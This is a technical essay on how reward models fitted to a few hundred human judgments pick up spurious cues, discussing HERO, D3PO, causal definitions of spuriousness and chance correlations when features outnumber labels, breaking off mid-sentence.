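# Spurious cues in reward representations learned from very small feedback sets

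## How a few hundred judgments become a reward signal

Reward learning fits a numerical score to people's judgments, then tunes a machine learning system until its outputs score highly. Engineers use it when nobody can write the goal as a formula, as with a helpful answer or a picture of a hand without errors. The judgments often number in the hundreds of thousands, but some methods use only a few hundred, which one person can supply in minutes. A score fitted to so few judgments may reflect what the person wanted, but it may also reflect spurious cues, which are features that happened to come along with it, such as the background colour of the pictures the person liked.

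*HERO* (Hiranaka, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used feedback at this small scale to tune Stable Diffusion 1.5, a public text-to-image model. One prompt was "beautiful mountains viewed from a train window", for which the untuned model often left out the window frame or drew a view no passenger could have. A person marked each of 64 images good or bad and picked the single best. The researchers tuned the model on those marks, then generated 64 new images to be judged the same way. Eight rounds produced 512 marks. Evaluators spent about half a second on each image and a few seconds choosing the best, so the judging took roughly five minutes in total. In the last round, 99.5% of the images met the conditions for success, compared with 41.2% for the untuned model.

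The *evaluator* is the person or program that supplies the marks, and the *generator* is the image model. The *target* is what the evaluator, on reflection, wants rewarded. Here that meant mountains seen from inside a train, with no impossible rails and no trains about to collide. A *learned reward* is a score that researchers fit to the evaluator's marks and use in place of the target.

Learned rewards usually work on an *embedding* of an image rather than its raw pixels. An embedding is a list of numbers, often thousands long, that a neural network computes from the image, giving similar lists to images it treats as alike. The embedding and any scoring head that turns it into a single number make up the *reward representation*. Any feature of the image that affects the embedding can in principle change the score.

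### Fitting a score to comparisons

The older way from labels to a score goes through a statistical model of paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. *OneReward*, a paper on image generation, sets out the usual procedure: annotators see two outputs for the same input and choose one, and a reward model learns to predict the choices (*OneReward* (2025) is one of many papers to use it). If $r(x)$ is the score of output $x$, the Bradley-Terry probability that the evaluator prefers $A$ to $B$ is

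$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Only the gap between the scores matters. A gap of 0 gives even odds, a gap of 1 gives 73% and a gap of 3 gives 95%, and adding ten points to every image changes nothing. Fitting the model means choosing $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which is the same as minimising

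$$L = -\sum_i \log \sigma\big(r(w_i) - r(l_i)\big),$$

where $w_i$ is the winner and $l_i$ the loser of pair $i$.

With few labels, the easy option is to take a fixed embedding $e(x)$ from a network already trained on other data and learn only a scoring head. In the simplest case the head is a weighted sum, $r(x) = \theta \cdot e(x)$. One gradient step on a pair with winner $w$ and loser $l$ then moves the weights $\theta$ in proportion to $(1-p)\,(e(w) - e(l))$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gave to the winner. The step changes the weight on every coordinate where the winner and loser differ, whether or not that difference had anything to do with the evaluator's choice. If the preferred image has both a vase and a darker background, separating the effects of the two requires other pairs in which vases and dark backgrounds appear separately.

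Good and bad marks fit this scheme if researchers pair each good image with each bad one from the same batch. A batch with 20 good and 44 bad images gives 880 pairs, but these overlap heavily because they come from only 64 judgments. Researchers can instead train the reward model to predict the mark itself. In *Doctor Approved* (2025), a paper on generating skin-disease images, the reward model learns by squared error to predict 1 if an image satisfies every item on a checklist and 0 if it doesn't.

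To check a fitted score, researchers set aside some of the labels as a *held-out set*, fit the score on the rest, and count how often it agrees with the held-out labels. These labels normally come from the same evaluators and the same generator as the training labels. When the whole collection is small, the held-out set is small too. For example, a fifth of 512 labels is about 100, and an accuracy of 80% on 100 labels has a standard error of four percentage points.

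General-purpose image scorers avoid this problem by training on large datasets. The widely used PickScore learned from 584,000 preference pairs, and ImageReward learned from 137,000. Hiranaka and colleagues say a reward model usually needs more than 100,000 samples to generalize to new data.

It is possible to keep the Bradley-Terry loss and drop the separate reward model. Yang, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model*, did so with a method they named D3PO. It builds on direct preference optimization, a technique from language models, which puts the quantity

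$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}$$

into the loss where $r(x)$ would stand. Here $\pi_\theta$ is the generator under training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference copy of it, and $\beta$ is a constant. The score has moved inside the generator: an image scores highly if tuning has made it more probable. D3PO applies the idea to each of the steps by which the model turns noise into a picture, on the assumption that if the evaluator prefers the final image, every step on the way to it was better too. That assumption makes a label go further, and it also hands out credit quite freely.

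### Acting on the score

The simplest way to use a score is *best-of-N selection*, which generates $N$ outputs, scores them all and keeps the top one, without changing the generator. Reinforcement learning changes the generator's weights so that high-scoring outputs become more probable.

Both procedures shift the distribution of outputs away from where it started, and the usual measure of the shift is the *Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence*,

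$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(x)}\right].$$

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero if nothing has changed. Suppose a tuned generator produces only images of a kind that used to make up one eighth of its output, and their relative proportions stay the same. Each of these images is now eight times as probable, so the divergence is $\log 8 \approx 2.08$ nats.

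If the scores are continuous and never tie, best-of-N selection makes an output at quantile $u$ of the original scores $N u^{N-1}$ times as likely. Averaging the logarithm of that ratio over the selected outputs gives the KL divergence from the original distribution, $\log N - (N-1)/N$. This is 1.20 nats for the best of 8 and only 3.17 for the best of 64.

Many methods subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the generator near its starting point. Yang and colleagues derive D3PO from an objective of this kind, in which a larger $\beta$ keeps the generator closer to that point. The divergence measures how far the generator has moved but not in which direction, so the penalty is the same for a shift of two nats towards the target as for one of two nats towards dark backgrounds.

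### Rewarding similarity to one image

HERO (ICLR 2025) turns labels into a score without anything like a Bradley-Terry fit. On the project page, Hiranaka and colleagues divide each round into six steps, starting with a new batch of images and ending with the choice of noise for the next batch.

Stable Diffusion begins with random noise and removes it over a series of steps, 50 in most of these experiments. The result is a *latent*, a compressed code that a decoder turns into a picture. HERO stores the starting noise and the final latent of every image. The evaluator then marks each image good or bad and picks the best of the good ones.

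Next comes the embedding. A small network, with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, maps each latent to 4,096 numbers, and a further head of three layers reduces these to 512 for the purpose of training. The training uses a *triplet loss*, so called because it compares three images at a time: the best image $b$, a good image $g$ and a bad image $n$. In its standard form, with $S$ for the cosine similarity of two embedded images, the loss for one triplet is

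$$\max\{\, S(b, n) - S(b, g) + \alpha,\; 0 \,\}.$$

With the margin $\alpha$ at 0.5, as in HERO, the loss falls to zero once the good image's similarity to the best image exceeds the bad image's by at least 0.5. The formula printed in the paper swaps the two similarity terms, which would be right if $S$ were a distance, but the text defines $S$ as cosine similarity. Minimizing the loss as printed would push good images away from the best one and pull bad images towards it. This contradicts the paper's own account of good images clustering around the best, so the researchers almost certainly intended the standard form.

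The reward of an image is then the cosine similarity between its 4,096 numbers and those of the best image:

$$R(x) = \frac{e(x) \cdot e(b)}{\|e(x)\|\,\|e(b)\|}.$$

The best image always gets a reward of 1. Two images that the evaluator marked good can get different rewards depending on how close they are to the best image, so a yes-or-no mark becomes a graded signal.

Every other image has to match the vector of a single best image, which can carry traces of that image's season, light and framing. Triplet training counteracts this only for features that vary among the good images. If some good images show summer and others winter, the network must learn to place them near the best image regardless of season, but if all of them show summer, the loss doesn't push the network to ignore season.

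HERO tunes the generator with DDPO, an existing reinforcement learning method that treats each denoising step as an action and makes the steps that led to high rewards more probable. Clipping keeps each update close to the previous version of the generator but does not limit the total change over eight rounds. Half of the next batch of images starts from noise near that behind the best image, and the other half starts from noise near that behind the images the evaluator liked, spread evenly among them. When the researchers drew all the noise from around the best image, training became less stable early on, and they warn that the model could settle on a poor output.

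HERO computes rewards only for the batch that the evaluator has just marked, and the evaluator provides new marks every round. This can limit the damage from a bad embedding. A scorer that researchers fit once to 512 labels and then apply to thousands of new images has no such safeguard.

### What 512 labels achieved

Hiranaka and colleagues ran four tasks with 512 human labels each. The success rates for HERO are averages over three evaluators, each with a separate random seed and 64 images from the final round. The table also gives their results for several alternatives: a longer prompt that GPT-4 wrote, with no labels; DreamBooth, which tunes the generator on a few example images, here four that the evaluator chose; and DDPO with PickScore as the reward.

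| Task | Untuned | Longer prompt | DreamBooth | PickScore | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One blue rose in a vase | 0.354 | 0.479 | 0.479 | 0.710 | 0.807 |
| Black cat in a cardboard box | 0.422 | 0.365 | 0.453 | 0.555 | 0.750 |
| Narcissus and its reflection | 0.406 | 0.276 | 0.854 | 0.615 | 0.912 |
| Mountains from a train window | 0.412 | 0.938 | 0.922 | 0.375 | 0.995 |

HERO scores highest on every task, but its lead varies considerably. On the train-window task, the longer prompt alone reached 0.938, so most of the reported improvement did not require human labels. The rose and cat tasks are better evidence that the labels help, but the three evaluators' results also varied most on these tasks, with standard deviations of 0.115 and 0.130.

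The PickScore column shows results for a scorer trained on more than a thousand times as many labels as HERO used. PickScore helped on three tasks. On the train-window task it ended at 0.375, below the untuned model's 0.412, after 50 rounds of training instead of HERO's eight. With about 200 images on each side, a gap of that size could easily be chance, so it is safer to conclude only that PickScore did not help. Hiranaka and colleagues suggest that people in general prefer a landscape without a window in the way. If so, PickScore accurately reflected the preferences in its labels, but those preferences conflicted with the goal of this task.

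A fifth task allows a comparison with D3PO. The prompt was "1 hand", and success meant a hand with a normal number of fingers in a possible pose. For D3PO, Yang and colleagues had people sort 1,000 images in each of five rounds. With those 5,000 labels, D3PO produced a normal hand 33.3% of the time. HERO's rate rose from 11.9% to 34.2% with 1,152 labels. The D3PO figure comes from the original paper, so different people decided which hands were normal, and the comparison would shift if one group was stricter.

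To test how much the learned embedding contributes to HERO's success, Hiranaka and colleagues compared versions of the method on the narcissus task, again with 512 labels, and judged 200 images from each. The untuned model scored 0.40. Training it with a reward of 1 for good images and 0 for bad ones, without an embedding, raised the score to 0.78. Rewarding similarity to the average of all good images gave 0.76 with Stable Diffusion's own latents and 0.82 with the learned embedding. Rewarding similarity to the single best image, in the learned embedding, gave 0.91.

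Comparing 0.76 with 0.82 isolates the effect of the embedding, since those two versions use the same kind of reward. With 200 images each, the difference is about one and a half standard errors, which is too small to be conclusive. The evidence for the increase from 0.82 to 0.91 is stronger, although the paper reports no repeat runs for this comparison, so we don't know how much the result would vary between training runs. Most of the improvement from 0.40 came from marks and well-chosen starting noise, before any representation was used.

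### Other attempts to save labels

Later researchers have reduced the amount of feedback needed in different ways. In *Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design*, Schacht, Sheebaelhamd and colleagues (2025) use an algorithm that picks the comparisons that carry the most information about the user's preferences. When they adapted an image generator to a user's style, the algorithm needed fewer comparisons than random selection.

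Other methods use the feedback to search for one particular picture. In *Personalized Image Generation via Human-in-the-loop Bayesian Optimization* (2026), the user sees several images per round and selects those closest to the one they have in mind, and a statistical search method proposes the next set. In *Bridging the Intention-Expression Gap* (2026), 15 volunteers steered a generator towards an image in front of them. They were satisfied after 11.2 rounds on average, compared with 13.9 with an earlier method. Both methods use very little feedback, but they use it to guide a search while a person watches, which is easier than tuning a generator that will later run alone.

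In *SAIL* (He, Fu and colleagues, 2026), "minimal" feedback means 50,000 human preference pairs, far more than a few hundred but only about 6% of the 851,293 in the full dataset. After training on these pairs, the generator makes eight images per prompt, ranks them by its implicit reward, and trains on the best and the worst, along with some of the human pairs. With three rounds of this self-training, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.233 on ImageReward, above the 0.206 of a model that used about 800,000 human pairs, but it scored slightly lower than that model on PickScore. Any cue that the generator picks up from the human pairs can then determine how it ranks its own images.

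For language models, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) used fewer than 20,000 labels to match the result of 200,000. For image generators, *Selective Timestep Weighting and Advantage-Based Replay for Sample-Efficient Diffusion RLHF* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Mukhopadhyay, 2026) reports up to a sixfold gain in sample efficiency. In the workshop version, however, the feedback came from five automatic scores, including image file size, and the generalisation tests used 4,000 queries to those scores. Personalized reward models also need more data than HERO. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) uses 70,000 ratings.

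### Which features the embedding followed

In HERO's four main tasks, the evaluators who gave the labels also judged success. Each rated the final images of every method for one seed. They followed written conditions, which leaves less room for personal taste. Still, an evaluator who unknowingly favours bright pictures when labelling may favour them again when counting successes, and the success rate would then rise as the bias grew. Hiranaka and colleagues add some automatic measures, including scores for how well an image matches its prompt, and these generally improved. But these measures assess only the finished images, not what the embedding responded to during training, and the paper contains no experiment that changes one feature of an image and measures the effect on the reward.

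The closest thing to such a test comes from two evaluators who trained separate models on the train-window prompt. One liked green scenery and the other liked snow. When the researchers gave both models a new prompt, about a hiker looking at mountains from a hilltop, the first produced green landscapes and the second snowy ones. The written conditions for success mention neither greenery nor snow, so the tuned models had picked up something beyond those conditions. Hiranaka and colleagues describe it as a personal preference that the method learned, which is reasonable because the evaluators did have these preferences. But a model would behave the same way if its evaluator had cared only about the window and the best images had happened to be green. The researchers also reused the stored starting noise for the new prompt, so part of the colour may have come directly from the noise rather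 than through the learned reward.

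## What makes a cue spurious

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when neither variable causes the other and the correlation comes from coincidence or from a third variable that affects both. For learned rewards, the most useful version of this idea uses an intervention. A cue is spurious if changing it in an output, while holding fixed everything the target depends on, changes the learned reward but not the target. In the train-window task, whether greenery was a spurious cue depends on whether the target would have changed if the same pictures had shown snow.

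In symbols, let $x_c$ be the output $x$ with the cue set to the value $c$ and the rest left alone. Let $r$ be the learned reward and let $T$ measure how well an output meets the target. The cue is spurious at $x$ if there are two values $c$ and $c'$ for which

$$T(x_c) = T(x_{c'}) \quad \text{but} \quad r(x_c) \neq r(x_{c'}).$$

Even a tiny difference in $r$ satisfies this, so in practice the size of the difference matters more than whether one exists. A repainted sky that adds 1 point to the score can change many close choices, while one that adds 0.01 hardly matters.

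The definition adapts one from Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues' *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (2021). They call a predictor $f$ counterfactually invariant to a variable $Z$ if $f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))$ for all values $z$ and $z'$, where $X(z)$ is the input as it would have been with $Z$ set to $z$. For example, a classifier of restaurant reviews should give the same answer if "tasty Mexican food" becomes "tasty Indian food". Veitch and colleagues assume that an analyst has already decided that $Z$ should not matter. Including $T$ in the definition makes that decision explicit, and most of the hard cases depend on it.

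A cue can also be spurious in one output and relevant in another. Film titles in a review usually have no bearing on whether the review is favourable. But *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) gives the example "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", where the title matters a great deal.

### Why correlation is not enough

Using a correlation instead of an intervention avoids the need to edit anything. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, split a language model's embedding into causal and non-causal factors and require the reward to be statistically independent of the non-causal ones. Their example of a non-causal factor is the length of a maths answer, which can change the reward even when the solution is no better.

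However, a reward can be invariant to a feature without being statistically independent of it. Suppose the correct reward is 1 for images with a window frame and 0 for all others, regardless of brightness. Suppose also that half the images in a batch have a frame, and that 80% of the framed images are bright compared with 20% of the rest. The average reward in this batch is then 0.8 for bright images and 0.2 for dark ones. Forcing the reward to be independent of brightness would make it less accurate.

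Veitch and colleagues show that the causal structure behind the data determines which independence condition an invariant predictor must meet. For some structures, the predictor must be independent of the cue across all examples, and for others only among examples with the same label. The window-frame reward meets the second condition because framed images all earn 1, whether they are bright or dark. Neither condition guarantees invariance. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025), which trains reward models under an independence constraint, also describes the constraint as only a necessary condition.

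### Four ways to get a misleading cue

Tien, He and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, draw the causal structure as a diagram. Causal features determine how good an output is, which influences the label. Nuisance features don't affect how good it is. The label also depends on the evaluator's noise and bias, which nobody observes directly. A reward model receives the features and labels but no indication of which features are causal.

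Nuisance features can correlate with causal ones, either because they share a cause or because of how people collected the data. For example, if people mostly photograph mountains from trains in summer, an image generator trained on their photographs will tend to draw window frames and green slopes together. *Beyond Reward Hacking* adds another route, in which a spurious factor such as length directly affects the human label.

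A *chance cue* correlates with the labels only in the sample the evaluator happened to mark. If half of a generator's images are green regardless of whether they show a window, five good images will all be green with probability 1/32. New labels from the same source would break the pattern.

A *confounded cue* correlates with the labels throughout the distribution that produced the labelled outputs, so new labels from that source will show the same correlation. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) describes a simulated example in which an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal while carrying a glass of water. The water ripples when the agent moves and calms when the agent stops. If the agent always walks straight to the goal and stops there, calm water predicts success, even though the agent can calm the water by stopping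 anywhere.

People can also create a confounded cue when they build a dataset. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) studies reward models that judge answers to questions about images. The makers of POVID, one of the datasets used, produced every rejected answer by inserting false details into a standard one, without a human verdict on each pair. The insertions often described things the question hadn't asked about, so irrelevant description became a sign of a rejected answer. A reward model trained on POVID chose correctly in 100% of held-out POVID pairs but in only 47.8% of pairs from one of the other datasets. With the images removed from both training and testing, accuracy on the held-out pairs was still 99.5%.

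A learned reward can also use a *relevant feature in the wrong form*. Tien and colleagues trained a reward for a feeding robot on 52,326 simulated preferences. The learned reward depended on the signed distance from spoon to mouth, but the target depended on the absolute distance. If $d$ is the spoon's position in centimetres relative to the mouth, positive in front of the face, then this part of the target is $-|d|$ and this part of the learned reward is $-d$. Both equal −3 when the spoon is three centimetres in front of the mouth, but when it is three centimetres behind, the target is still −3 and the learned reward is +3. The spurious cue is which side of the mouth the spoon is on at a given distance, not the spoon's position as a whole, since feeding someone depends on that position.

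The remaining case is *evaluator bias*, in which the cue did influence the evaluator, who would reject that influence on reflection. Someone who spends half a second on each image may approve bright ones more readily without ever having decided to reward brightness. A reward model that learns this preference represents the labels accurately, and it will predict that person's next labels better than a model that ignores brightness. If the model had instead learned a chance cue, a confounded cue or a wrong form, the evaluator's own labels on well-chosen outputs would contradict the learned reward. With evaluator bias, the labels agree with the learned reward, and both conflict with what the evaluator would say after thinking about it.

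### Green mountains, long answers and undecided evaluators

HERO's train-window task has two descriptions that imply different targets. The written success conditions don't mention scenery, but Hiranaka and colleagues also class the task as personalization, which they define as alignment with personal preferences, such as for certain colours or styles. Greenery is spurious if the target is the written conditions, but it is part of the target if that is whatever this evaluator wants to see. Repainting the green slopes as snow would change the learned reward by the same amount under either reading, so the edit can't be used to determine which is correct.

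Each taste carried over to the hiker prompt, but that doesn't settle whether it is spurious either. In the same paper, training the generator to avoid nudity with about 500 human marks on one prompt raised the share of safe images on 14 other prompts from 57.5% to 87.0%, which is the kind of transfer the researchers wanted. The evaluator did prefer green scenery, so it seems fair to count greenery as part of the target for the train window. It is less clear whether greenery is part of the target for the hiker, since a person who likes green valleys from a train may not want them in a picture of a winter hike. A preference that belongs to the target on one prompt can therefore be spurious on another.

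Answer length is a harder case because there are several ways to make an answer longer. Veitch and colleagues describe an enthusiastic reviewer who writes a longer, more detailed review, which other shoppers then find more helpful. The added detail improves the review, whereas repeating every sentence would lengthen it without improving it, and would probably make it worse. If readers want some detail, then a reward that rises with every extra word resembles the feeding robot's, because it uses a relevant feature in the wrong form. The effect of length is spurious once the content is fixed. Veitch and colleagues leave the choice of which dependencies count as spurious to each analyst and application. This makes sense for length because a reader who wants a full explanation and one who wants a quick answer can disagree about the same added paragraph without either being mistaken.

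An evaluator may also have no settled view, which differs from being indifferent. Someone indifferent between green and snowy slopes has a definite target, and any effect of colour on the learned reward is spurious. For someone who has never thought about it, $T(x_c)$ and $T(x_{c'})$ may have no fixed values to compare, and then we can't use the definition to decide whether the effect is spurious. Labels may not distinguish the two evaluators, because if both choose green half the time, the Bradley-Terry fit gives both colours the same score. Chen and colleagues let the evaluator flag two outputs as equally good, which avoids forcing a choice, but an undecided evaluator might also use that option.

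### Is every single-feature correlation spurious?

Some researchers have tried to define spuriousness without referring to what people want. The boldest attempt is in *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021), a paper about tests of language understanding.

1. Understanding language means combining many pieces of meaning, each of which carries little information about the whole.
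2. A competent speaker knows that "amazing" can appear in a negation, a metaphor or a sarcastic remark, and so would not judge a film review by that word alone.
3. A task that tests this competence should therefore make all labels equally likely given any single feature. With two labels, $p(y \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every feature $x_i$. Gardner and colleagues call such a task a competency problem.
4. If real data depart from this, the cause lies outside linguistic competence, for example in the words that reviewers habitually choose.
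5. So in a language understanding task, every correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious.

The argument is weakest where it moves from the second step to the third. A competent speaker can know that "amazing" is usually praise and still read the rest of the sentence. Gardner and colleagues accept that the correlation is useful for classifying reviews accurately, but they want to remove it because their goal is to test understanding. Their conclusion therefore already depends on which goal they chose.

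Their model of biased data collection is useful even without that conclusion. A person draws examples from a balanced source and, whenever a certain feature appears with the negative label, throws the example away with probability $r$. Among the examples that contain the feature, the share with the positive label becomes

$$p(y=1 \mid x_i=1) = \frac{1}{2-r}.$$

If $r = 0.2$, the share is 55.6%. Collecting more data in the same way only makes the estimate of that share more precise. Gardner and colleagues test for such biases with the statistic $z = (\hat p - 0.5)/\sqrt{0.25/n}$, where $\hat p$ is the observed share and $n$ is the number of examples containing the feature. At a conventional one-sided 5% threshold ($z = 1.645$), a true share of 55.6% would typically reach significance only after about 220 examples containing the feature. A bias of this size could easily go undetected in a set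 of a few hundred labels, and a reward model could still learn it.

Adding annotators would tend to cancel out their unrelated biases, but not the biases they share. In each HERO run, one person supplies all the labels, so no other annotator's biases can offset that person's.

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies with a toy model of food reviews. Every sentence names a food and then describes it with a verb such as "was" or "wasn't" and an adjective. Only the verb and the adjective determine the sentiment. But positive reviews tend to be about pizza and negative ones about sushi: each of these pairings has probability $(1+\alpha)/4$, and each of the opposite pairings has probability $(1-\alpha)/4$. It follows that

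$$P(\text{positive} \mid \text{pizza}) = \frac{1+\alpha}{2}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.6$, 80% of pizza reviews are positive, yet changing "pizza" to "sushi" never changes the sentiment of a sentence. A word can also affect the sentiment without predicting it. Suppose reviewers use "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing" equally often to express approval, and "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious" equally often to express disapproval. Then neither "was" nor "delicious" predicts the sentiment by itself, although changing either one reverses it.

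Gardner and colleagues' criterion treats "pizza" and "delicious" alike whenever both correlate with the label. A criterion based on intervention distinguishes them and identifies the correlation more likely to fail elsewhere, since it is easier to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza than reviewers who use "delicious" as an insult. The intervention criterion is better for reward learning. An evaluator who asks for one blue rose will give more good marks to blue flowers, and a reward that ignored blueness would be useless. This example doesn't refute Gardner and colleagues, who restrict their claim to language understanding, but it shows that their first premise fails for many of the targets people want a generator to meet.

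Eisenstein acknowledges that his criterion requires domain knowledge to decide which changes leave the label alone. Joshi and colleagues show how much can depend on that knowledge. They measure a feature's *probability of necessity*, the chance that changing the feature would change the label, and its *probability of sufficiency*, the chance that adding the feature would produce the label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. The word "not" often scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency, so a good model must use it but can't rely on it alone. The window frame is similar, because an image without it fails, but an image with it can still fail if two trains are about to collide.

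The two kinds of feature need different tests. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes invariance tests, which make a change that should not matter, from sensitivity tests, which make the smallest change that should flip the label. Testing whether the reward relies too heavily on the window frame means keeping the frame and spoiling the rest of the picture, and the result depends on how the rest is spoiled. A fall in reward when the frame is deleted is not evidence of a fault.

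Joshi and colleagues found a large effect of this kind in a language task. They trained RoBERTa-large on MNLI, a large collection of human-labelled sentence pairs, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested it on pairs that share most of their words but where the second sentence does not follow from the first. The model was right on 93.6% of such pairs from MNLI and 56.2% of those from HANS, a purpose-built test with constructions that are rare in MNLI. Either test alone would give a misleading idea of how much the model relied on shared words.

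### What researchers mean by the word

Bell and Wang (2024) take the objection further in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*. They examined how 287 machine learning papers describe spurious correlations and found that only 12, or 4%, used a causal definition. The others used one or more of four looser standards: generalization to new data (44% of the papers), relevance to the task (36%), avoidance of harm (28%) and resemblance to human reasoning (18%). Bell and Wang conclude that spuriousness usually reflects what a developer or user intends and is rarely a property of the data.

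In the green mountains example, greenery is spurious by the standard of relevance, since the written task never mentions it, but legitimate by the standard of human-likeness, because a human used it. It also generalized, at least to the hiker prompt, and it harms nobody.

Bell and Wang also give an example of a correlation that is spurious in the causal sense but perfectly reliable. The moon's phase affects both the tides and the brightness of the night, so one predicts the other even though changing the tide would not brighten the sky. A forecaster can use that correlation safely. But tuning a generator on a learned reward changes the outputs themselves, which is more like moving the water in the hope of brightening the night. This is a good reason to keep the interventional definition for learned rewards, even though most of the literature does without it. Bell and Wang's objection still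 applies to $T$, which has to come from somebody's intentions.

### What more labels can settle

Collecting more labels, including labels on edited outputs, makes it possible to tell most of the cases apart. The table shows the pattern to expect when the learned reward responds to a cue.

| Case | Does the correlation recur in new labels from the same source? | Do the labels change when only the cue changes? | Does the evaluator endorse the effect on reflection? |
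|---|---|---|---|
| Chance cue | No | No | No |
| Confounded cue | Yes | No | No |
| Relevant feature in the wrong form | Yes | Yes, but differently from the learned reward | Only in the right form |
| Evaluator bias | Yes | Yes | No |
| Genuine preference | Yes | Yes | Yes |

New labels on ordinary outputs can distinguish a cue that matched the original labels by chance from other cues. Labels on edited pairs, such as the same mountain in summer and in winter, show whether the evaluator responds to the cue. Neither test can distinguish evaluator bias from genuine preference, because both lead the evaluator to give the same labels.

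In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour $\pi = p(R)$. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Suppose an evaluator always marks green images as better. The evaluator may like green and report it faithfully, may not care about colour but be swayed by it, or may dislike green and choose the opposite of what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the person's behaviour in every situation, so observing more behaviour cannot help.

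Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour is generally not the right one. If a planner $p$ and a reward $R$ explain the behaviour, then so do the opposite reward and a planner that reverses the reward it is given, and this second pair is almost as simple. Some absurd explanations, such as that the person wants nothing and acts by rote, are simpler than any realistic account of human biases. This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because simplicity depends on the language used to describe the explanations. But the conclusion that an observer needs some assumption about which behaviour reflects a person's wishes does not depend on it.

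People easily make such assumptions in everyday settings. A researcher could show the evaluator the summer and winter versions side by side, explain that the learned reward is higher for the summer version, and ask whether it should be. If the evaluator says no despite having marked the summer images higher, the researcher will probably trust the answer over the marks. This is usually sensible, but it assumes that a considered answer is a better guide to what someone wants than a half-second judgment, and no number of half-second judgments could establish that.

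## Overfitting: chance correlations when features outnumber labels

Chance cues are in principle the easiest misleading cues to remove, because new labels from the same source break the pattern. But with only a few hundred labels, there can be a great many of them, and some look convincing. An embedding often has a thousand or more coordinates, and some will match the evaluator's choices by luck. A scoring head can put weight on any coordinate, including these. A reward model that relies on such coincidences is overfitting, meaning it fits patterns in its training labels that don't recur in new ones.

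In this example, an evaluator compares 300 pairs of images. For pair $i$, let $x_i$ be the embedding of the left image minus the embedding of the right one, and let $y_i$ be $+1$ if the evaluator chose the left image and $-1$ otherwise. There are $n = 300$ labels and $d = 1{,}024$ features. We assume the features are statistically independent and standardized (rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1). Real embeddings don't fully meet these assumptions, and the difference matters.

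### The largest chance correlation

A feature unrelated to the evaluator's choices will still have a nonzero correlation with the labels in any one sample. Across samples, this correlation has a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.058. If all 1,024 features are irrelevant, about 51 will pass a conventional 5% significance test.

The strongest one matters most. The probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$ falls roughly like $e^{-t^2/2}$, which equals $1/d$ when $t = \sqrt{2 \ln d}$. The largest of $d$ independent draws should therefore lie near that value, and the largest chance correlation near

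$$\max_j |r_j| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln d}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{13.9}{300}} \approx 0.2.$$

Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, derive a more exact distribution, in which $n$ times the square of the largest correlation is about $2 \ln d - \ln \ln d$, plus a random term that does not grow with $d$. For the example, this gives a typical largest correlation of 0.20, with fewer than one sample in twenty exceeding 0.24.

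A chance correlation of 0.2 is easy to mistake for a preference. If a feature takes two values equally often, a correlation of this size means that it correctly predicts the chosen image in 60% of the pairs. A researcher who saw that the evaluator had picked the darker image in 180 of 300 pairs would probably conclude that this person likes dark images. That would be sensible if the researcher had chosen the feature in advance, since luck produces so lopsided a count only about once in 2,000 times. But a fitting procedure uses all 1,024 features at once, and among that many it is not unusual for one to reach this correlation by chance.

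Adding labels reduces the largest chance correlation much faster than removing features does. With 30,000 labels, it drops from about 0.20 to 0.02. Cutting the features from 1,024 to 30 only lowers it to about 0.13, because the correlation depends on the number of features, $d$, only through a logarithm.

A scoring head also combines features, which makes chance correlations stronger. By Fan and colleagues' formula, the best combination of ten irrelevant features out of 1,024 would correlate with the 300 labels at about 0.5. Their example uses measurements of gene activity in 90 people. A standard selection method picked 25 out of 47,292 measurements to predict the activity of one gene, and the refitted prediction correlated with the true values at 0.92. That figure should be compared with the best correlation that any 25 measurements could reach if none had any connection to the gene, which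 is very high with so many to choose from.

Correlated features offer fewer independent chances for a coincidence, but the benefit may be small. Fan and colleagues ran simulations with 1,000 features and 50 to 200 observations, and found that making half the features correlate with one another at 0.8 changed the distribution of chance correlations only modestly.

### Why perfect training accuracy proves nothing

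A linear scoring head with weights $\theta$ gets pair $i$ right if $y_i\,\theta \cdot x_i > 0$. Getting every pair right therefore means finding a plane through the origin that puts all the pairs with $y_i = +1$ on one side and all the others on the other side. In 1965 Thomas Cover counted how many of the $2^n$ possible labellings allow this. *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks* (2026) restates his theorem. If the points are in *general position*, meaning that any $d$ or fewer of them are linearly independent, the number is

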